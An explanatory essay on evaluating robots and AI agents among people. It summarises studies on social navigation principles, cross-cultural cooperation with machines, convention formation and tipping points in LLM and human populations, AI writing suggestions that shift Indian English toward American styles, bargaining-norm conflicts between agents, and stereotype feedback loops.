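*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) lists eight principles for robots that move among people. Seven are goals: safety, comfort, legibility (people can tell what the robot intends), politeness, following social norms, understanding others, and taking the initiative to prevent or resolve conflicts. The eighth, context, determines how much each goal matters. A hospital robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor can be less polite than one delivering the post. Owners should settle these priorities before the trial, because afterwards they may be tempted to favour whichever measure their agent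 did best on.

A tested questionnaire is better than a new one for measuring people's opinions of an agent. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) developed scales for how cooperative a partner seems and how much the work feels like teamwork, using data from 409 people. Of these, 94 played Hanabi with another person as well as with two programs. A human partner is a useful comparison in any trial, since people may give a low rating to any stranger they have to work with.

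### Attitudes to machines in Japan and the United States

People may also treat an agent differently just because it is a machine, and the size of this effect can vary by country. For *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Japan play a game for money with either a person or a program, and compared the results with those of 604 people in the United States from an earlier study.

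Some participants played the Trust game, in which the first player can take 30 points for each player or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first player. Others played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both choose at once and each earns more by being selfish, whatever the other does. The program cooperated as often as people in the same role had. The table shows how often participants cooperated.

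| Role | Japan, with a person | Japan, with a program | US, with a person | US, with a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second player in the Trust game | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

Participants who had exploited a cooperative program rated their guilt at 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States, on a scale from 0 to 6. This may help explain the difference, but the study shows only a correlation.

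The results don't prove that people in Japan treat programs exactly as they treat people. Karpus and colleagues calculated that they had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap as small as the one they observed in Japan. The evidence that the countries differ is much stronger for the Trust game than for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Japanese data date from 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. Also, no person benefited from the program's winnings, whereas a delivery robot's delays cost somebody money.

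Still, a robot that gives way might move quickly through Tokyo but lose time in New York because more people there push past it, even if its conventions suited both cities. The crossed design removes this effect if people push past both agents equally, but not if one agent yields by convention and the other keeps going, because the yielding agent is easier to exploit.

### Translation, novelty and convenient volunteers

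Translation can change what a questionnaire measures. A question about feeling comfortable may become one about physical ease. To catch such changes, one person can translate the questions into the new language and another can translate them back for comparison. Karpus and colleagues did this with Google Translate for the key parts of their instructions.

Even when a rating scale is translated perfectly, one group may avoid the ends of it. Karpus and colleagues checked for this by looking at games in which both sides had cooperated, and found that Japanese participants reported extreme feelings as readily as Americans did. Counting who gave way avoids the problem because it doesn't rely on ratings.

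People's familiarity with an agent affects both how well they perform with it and what they think of it. In Siu and colleagues' trial, scores rose significantly from the first set of games to the second, whichever agent people played with first. Francis and colleagues report robot researchers' impression that newcomers are less forgiving of a robot's errors than researchers are, and that the staff who look after robots every day are the most forgiving. A developer who tests a robot on colleagues will therefore probably hear more favorable opinions than newcomers would give. The owners should test some people repeatedly over several weeks, but report first meetings separately, because a hospital visitor may meet the robot only once.

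Students and online volunteers are easy to recruit, but a hospital robot will also meet elderly patients, children and porters pushing beds. A few keen participants can also dominate the data. Fukushima and colleagues analysed games that people played with programs, and two people supplied 53% of the human plays. Counting each participant equally lowered the average convention gap from 16.4 to 14.6 points.

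### From the laboratory to the ward

Francis and colleagues recommend combining controlled experiments with studies in real settings. For the corridor robot, the owners could start in a laboratory with head-on, overtaking and crossing encounters, using the crossed design. They could then ask recruits to walk freely on invented errands, which produces crowds and surprises, and finally run the robot on one ward. Laboratory instructions can make people behave unnaturally. Encounters on a ward are natural but impossible to repeat exactly.

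The guidelines also call for a clear question, informed consent and active protection against accidents. On the ward, someone should be ready to stop the robot, and the owners need a privacy review before its cameras record patients. Neither the participants nor the people who score the videos should know which version of the robot they are seeing. The trial report should describe the users, the space, the robot's task and the local culture, so other hospitals can judge whether the results apply to them.

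An average can hide a group that the agent serves badly. If 60% of encounters go smoothly for wheelchair users, who account for 5% of encounters, and 97% do for everyone else, the overall figure is about 95%. Small groups therefore need separate results. They also need extra recruits, because a few encounters can easily miss a problem. A robot that causes trouble in 26% of encounters with wheelchair users has about a 5% chance of causing none in ten independent encounters.

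### An acceptance checklist

The owners should agree on the numerical limits before they see any results, and accept the agent only if all of these hold:

- With people from the receiving group, the agent does at least as well as any other version the owners could deploy.
- Near misses stay below the agreed limit, in crowds as well as in single encounters.
- People don't have to give way to the agent much more often than they do to one another.
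- Most participants would continue with the agent, including those most experienced in the local way of doing things.
- The worst-served subgroup meets the same minimum standard as everyone else, whatever the overall average.
- The results hold both at first meetings and after several weeks.
- Staff on site can stop the agent at once, and a named person has the authority to withdraw it.
- The owners will withdraw the agent after any injury, or if near misses exceed the limit or any subgroup falls below the minimum, and will return it only after a new trial.

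## How the agent changes the group, and who should adapt

A trial shows how well an agent suits a group at the time, but the agent may later change the group. A single robot in a busy corridor can't change which side people walk on, so it has to conform or keep getting blocked. Fifty copies of the robot might change which side people use, because people would meet them often enough to form habits around them.

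In the passing game, people who knew exactly how much of the oncoming traffic kept to each side would switch sides only if more than half of it kept to the other side. But in experiments with people and with language models, minorities much smaller than half have changed a group's convention.

### The naming game

Researchers often use the naming game to study how conventions form. The members of a group meet only in pairs, but they all end up using the same name for something, even though none of them is trying to unite the group. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes the minimal version. A randomly chosen speaker uses a name it knows, or invents one if it knows none. If the listener knows the name too, both forget all their other names. Otherwise, the listener adds the name to its list.

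In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had 24 copies of one language model play a coordination game, repeatedly pairing two at random. Both copies chose from the same ten letters, and each gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy could see its last five games, but the prompt didn't mention a wider population. The whole group settled on one letter with all four models tested, and took no more than 15 rounds with three of them.

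The letters were equally good, but groups settled on some far more often than others. When the only choices were Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 with no history picked each about half the time, yet all 40 groups settled on M.

The preference for M came from how the copies reacted to failure. After one failed game, a copy nearly always switched to its partner's letter. After two failures in a row, a copy that had played M and then Q returned to M 85% of the time, while one that had played Q and then M returned to Q only 45% of the time. By the third game, copies chose M about 56% of the time, and this lead grew with further games. An auditor who tested one copy with no history would have found no preference.

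The effect wasn't equally clear in every model. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose one letter 26 times and the other 14 times. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

Critics objected that the models might be reproducing naming-game experiments from their training text. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues point out that groups developed biases that individual agents didn't start with. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), Bin Tareaf tested twelve smaller models and found that ten formed conventions, largely because copies of a model already leaned towards the same names. When each copy saw the names in its own random order, seven of the eight models tested still agreed every time, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long.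 Copies of one model therefore start out closer to agreement than a group of strangers does.

### How large a minority has to be

Ashery and colleagues next started with groups that already agreed on a letter and made some copies use the other one in every game. The table shows how many of these committed copies it took to convert the rest. The "strong" letter is the one that groups of that model more often chose on their own.

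| Model | Copies in the group | Needed to overturn the strong letter | Needed to overturn the weak letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Groups of Llama 3.1 abandoned the weak letter without any committed copies, while Llama 2 needed a committed majority to overturn the strong one. The Llama 3 copies remembered three games instead of five, which may have made them easier to convert. These are all older models, but others vary too. In Bin Tareaf's tests, a committed minority of 20% was enough to overturn the convention for two models, while two others kept theirs even against 40%.

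Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) had already run a similar game with people in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They put 194 participants into ten online groups of 20 to 30. Random pairs tried to give the same name to a picture of a face, earning money if they matched and losing money if they didn't. Once a group had agreed on a name, the researchers introduced confederates who always used a different one.

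In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, the convention survived, and an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name by the end. In the five groups with 25% to 31%, most of the others switched. One of the successful groups had just one more confederate than the failed group paired with it. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the tipping point in this game was probably around that range.

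A committed minority can change the name a group uses because people choose based on recent experience. Centola and colleagues found that a memory of about 12 games fitted their participants' choices well. If 15% of a group is committed to a new name and everyone else uses the old one, an ordinary member has about a 0.5% chance of having met the new name in at least half of their last 12 games. With 25% committed, the chance is about 5%. Each person who switches makes the new name more common for everybody else, so more people switch. With a smaller minority, the few converts mostly meet the old name and go back to it.

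### Why neither figure fits a mixed group

Neither experiment mixed people with programs, and Ashery and colleagues leave mixed groups to future work. The results therefore don't show that a hospital is safe as long as robots make up less than a quarter of its corridor traffic. Centola and colleagues also say that 25% isn't a universal value. In their model, the threshold falls when people remember fewer encounters and rises somewhat when they are attached to the old convention.

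Agents' share of the population can also understate their share of people's encounters. Suppose a building has 5 robots and 95 people, and each robot has ten times as many encounters as a person. Robots are 5% of the population, but about a third of each person's encounters are with robots.

An agent's effect on a group also depends on who meets whom. In the human experiment, anyone could meet anyone, but a hospital robot may spend all day on one ward and could change that ward's habits without affecting the rest of the building. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) reports that movement and the pattern of contacts affect how conventions tip in simulations. Even a single model can behave unpredictably. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) allows for pairs of words on which a population never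 agrees, even after 100,000 rounds.

The biggest difference may be that people can see which of their partners are robots. Players in the naming game couldn't tell, so each odd choice counted as evidence about the whole group. In a corridor, people could learn to keep right for robots and left for one another. The robots would then create a new convention without disturbing the old one, however many robots there were.

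Whether the robots change the group's convention also depends on their training. A robot with a fixed policy acts like one of Centola's confederates, the committed minority who never give in, but a robot that updates its beliefs after each encounter would probably adopt the local side before it converted anyone.

Owners therefore have to measure what happens, which they can do by recording which side people take when they pass other people, before the robots arrive and again some months later. They would need about 200 independent passings each time to have a good chance of noticing a fall from 90% keeping left to 80%. Comparing the results with those from a similar building without robots would help show whether the robots caused the change.

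### Writing suggestions and American English

A program can also change how people behave even when they don't need to coordinate with it. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States who had always lived in their country. Each wrote four short pieces in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 65 participants chosen at random saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept by pressing a key.

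The researchers turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its content and style, and measured how similar the lists were. They also trained a program to guess the writer's country.

| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct guesses of the writer's country, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Correct guesses, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |

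Average similarity rose by 0.44 standard deviations. The result is most striking for emails, where always guessing "India" would have been right almost as often as the program was, because Indians made up 55% of the writers who had suggestions. The emails weren't about food or festivals, so the suggestions must have affected more than the choice of topic.

The suggestions also made texts more alike within each country, which is unsurprising when one program writes about half of everybody's text. To measure how far each group had moved towards the other, Agarwal and colleagues compared writers who had suggestions with writers from the other country who didn't. Suggestions brought Indian texts closer to unassisted American ones with an effect size of 0.22, and American texts closer to unassisted Indian ones with an effect size of 0.12. Without suggestions, Indian writers used a smaller variety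 of words than Americans, with an effect size of 0.41, but this difference almost vanished when both groups had suggestions.

The suggestions also changed the content. When Indians wrote about Diwali without help, they described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. With suggestions, they wrote more about family gatherings, gifts and happiness. The first festival GPT-4o suggested was always Christmas.

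Part of the difference between the countries may come from how much people used the program, which supplied 53% of the Indian texts and 42% of the American ones. The effects on similarity are small, and they are less certain than the number of comparisons suggests, because the thousands of pairs of texts came from only 118 people. According to *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026), this kind of similarity score partly reflects length, though the texts here were about equally long in all four groups. The experiment shows a change in what a group writes, but it didn't test whether people kept writing this way once the suggestions stopped, so it doesn't show that the group's conventions changed.

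Later evidence from scientific publishing supports this. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) found that after the release of ChatGPT, AI-assisted papers from outside the United States became more similar to American ones than comparable unassisted papers did. The shift was small, ranging from 0.2% in the social sciences to 0.5% in engineering. It could still add up, because AI use grew most in countries where English is not the main language. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) found that the share of AI-generated sentences in biomedical papers rose by two percentage points more in those countries than in English-speaking ones.

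*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) suggests that models steer writers this way because their training text is mostly English, especially American English. But many scientists want to sound like the journals they submit to. The same shift would be more worrying in family letters or local newspapers.

### Who should adapt

The usual answer is that the agent should adapt, because people didn't choose the change. A developer can retrain one policy and copy it to every robot, while thousands of people would each have to unlearn a habit. Accepting an agent's suggestions is also weak evidence that people consent to the change. The Indian writers accepted each suggestion freely and finished about 35% faster than those without suggestions, but no one asked them whether Indian English should become more American. Agarwal and colleagues propose that writing tools ask users for samples of their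 writing, or for the setting in which they will use the tool, even if this makes the tool less convenient to start using.

Conforming to the group is a good default when the possible conventions are of equal value, such as walking on the left or the right. The case for conforming is weaker when a group's convention is dangerous or unfair, because an agent that always conforms helps to keep it going, and some people in the group may already want to change it.

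Sometimes the group would do better to adapt. Suppose 55% of the people in a corridor keep left and 45% keep right. When two of them meet, their expected payoff in the passing game is only 0.01, so they have almost nothing to lose by changing. If robots that always kept left led everybody to do the same, the payoff would rise to 1.

A group with a settled convention has more to lose while changing to a new one. If people who all keep left gradually change to keeping right, their expected payoff falls from 1 to 0 at the halfway point before it recovers. Patients on crutches may suffer most from the confusion. The robots' owner gains most, because the robots don't have to be retrained, and is therefore a poor judge of whether the new convention is better. A hospital could avoid a gradual change by consulting staff and patients, putting up signs and setting a date for the switch, as Sweden did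 for its traffic. It is easier to refuse an agent that steers one partner towards a better convention than a fleet that has already changed the convention in the corridor.

It may also be best for neither side to adapt, and for the agent to behave plainly, in a way people recognise as a machine's. A robot could always pull over to the wall and show a light when it is waiting. A payment agent could announce that it is a program and pays the amount on the meter. People who see a machine get a local courtesy right may assume that it understands the rest of their etiquette, and trust it with something it will get wrong. A distinct machine manner makes that mistake less likely, and makes it easier for people to keep their habits with machines separate from their habits with one another.

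But somebody has to design the plain manner, and what seems neutral to a developer in California may seem curt in Tehran. Participants in the greeting experiment in Egypt and Japan didn't excuse the foreign robots just because they were obviously machines. Some tasks also leave no neutral choice. A robot that can't stop has to pass on one side or the other, and a writing tool produces text that goes out under the user's name. A machine manner works best where the agent can wait or explain itself, and where people meet it often enough to learn what it does.

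### Bargaining norms

When a convention favours one side, someone loses out by adapting to it. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when developers separately train cooperative agents that apply different standards of fairness.

Suppose two companies' agents can agree on plan B, which gives the first company 4 and the second 1, or on plan S, which gives each of them 2. If they don't agree, both companies get nothing. An agent trained to maximise the total payoff chooses B, for a total of 5 rather than 4. An agent trained to maximise the smaller payoff chooses S. Tossing a coin to choose between the plans gives the companies 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximises the product of their average payoffs, another standard measure of fairness. Each agent does well with a copy of itself, but if one insists on B and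 the other on S, both companies get nothing.

This problem is harder than the restaurant game from the first section. In that game the two options are symmetric, so a coin toss that both people could see would be an obvious compromise.

Stastny and colleagues propose an agent that can follow several norms and switch between them depending on what its partner does. Such agents cooperated significantly more often in their experiments, but they can be exploited. If the second company's agent accepts either plan, the first company has a strong incentive to send an agent that insists on B, and the flexible agent will get 1 every time instead of 2. An agent that refuses to give way avoids this, but gets nothing whenever it meets another that also refuses. Stastny and colleagues conclude that no agent can fully escape this trade-off.

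An agent can at least reject deals that no impartial idea of fairness supports. In one paper's example, one agreement pays the parties 15 and 10, and another pays them 1 and 11. The second has a lower total, a lower minimum and a wider gap, so only the party that gets 11 has a reason to prefer it. An agent shouldn't accept such a deal just because it is the local convention. Where several deals are defensible, the agent's owners should decide before deployment which ones it may accept and how much it may give up to reach agreement.

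### Costs to minorities within a group

A convention can also disadvantage some members of the receiving group, and an agent that learns it may worsen that disadvantage. In *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations*, Gelpí, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated workers who were skilled at chopping wood, mining stone or building houses. To sell wood or stone, a worker had to bring what a buyer expected. The buyer, another learning program, could see each worker's identity code.

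When the codes revealed nothing about skills, the buyer learned to judge workers individually, and 95% of the time it predicted the goods that matched their skill. Then part of the code became a group label. One group had two woodcutters for every miner. The buyer could still have learned about each worker, but the label was quicker to learn, so the buyer came to expect wood from nearly everyone in that group. Miners who brought stone couldn't sell it, so many made the buyer's expectation look correct by switching to wood, which they were bad at collecting.

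Workers in the majority earned an average of 1.36 points more reward than similar workers in the first simulation, while those in the minority earned 3.62 points less. The average for all workers barely changed, so an owner who looked only at the overall score would have missed the harm to the minority. The effect was stronger in larger populations, where learning about every individual takes longer.

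The researchers then gradually replaced the workers with new ones whose skills were unrelated to their labels. The stereotype still grew stronger, because newcomers earned more by doing what the buyer expected. Even a new buyer with no experience learned it from the workers' behaviour. By then, workers overall were earning clearly less than before the replacements began.

People behaved in much the same way. In an online version with 447 participants, those playing minority workers increasingly brought what the buyer expected, and those playing the buyer increasingly relied on the label. After all the workers had been replaced, participants overestimated how many members of a group shared its supposed skill by 19 percentage points. Only 13% of those playing the buyer thought the simulated world was unfair to the workers. How much they stereotyped was not meaningfully related to whether they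 favoured social hierarchy, so recruiting fair-minded people to supervise an agent may not prevent stereotyping.

Suppose a hospital installs a scheduling agent that adapts to local practice, and most nurses from one staffing agency have been taking night shifts. The agent offers nights to every nurse from that agency. Those who prefer days accept because they get few other offers, and the agent treats each acceptance as more evidence that they like nights. To break the loop, the hospital could have the agent ask each nurse what they want, offer everyone some day shifts, and compare how often nurses from each agency get the shifts they asked for.
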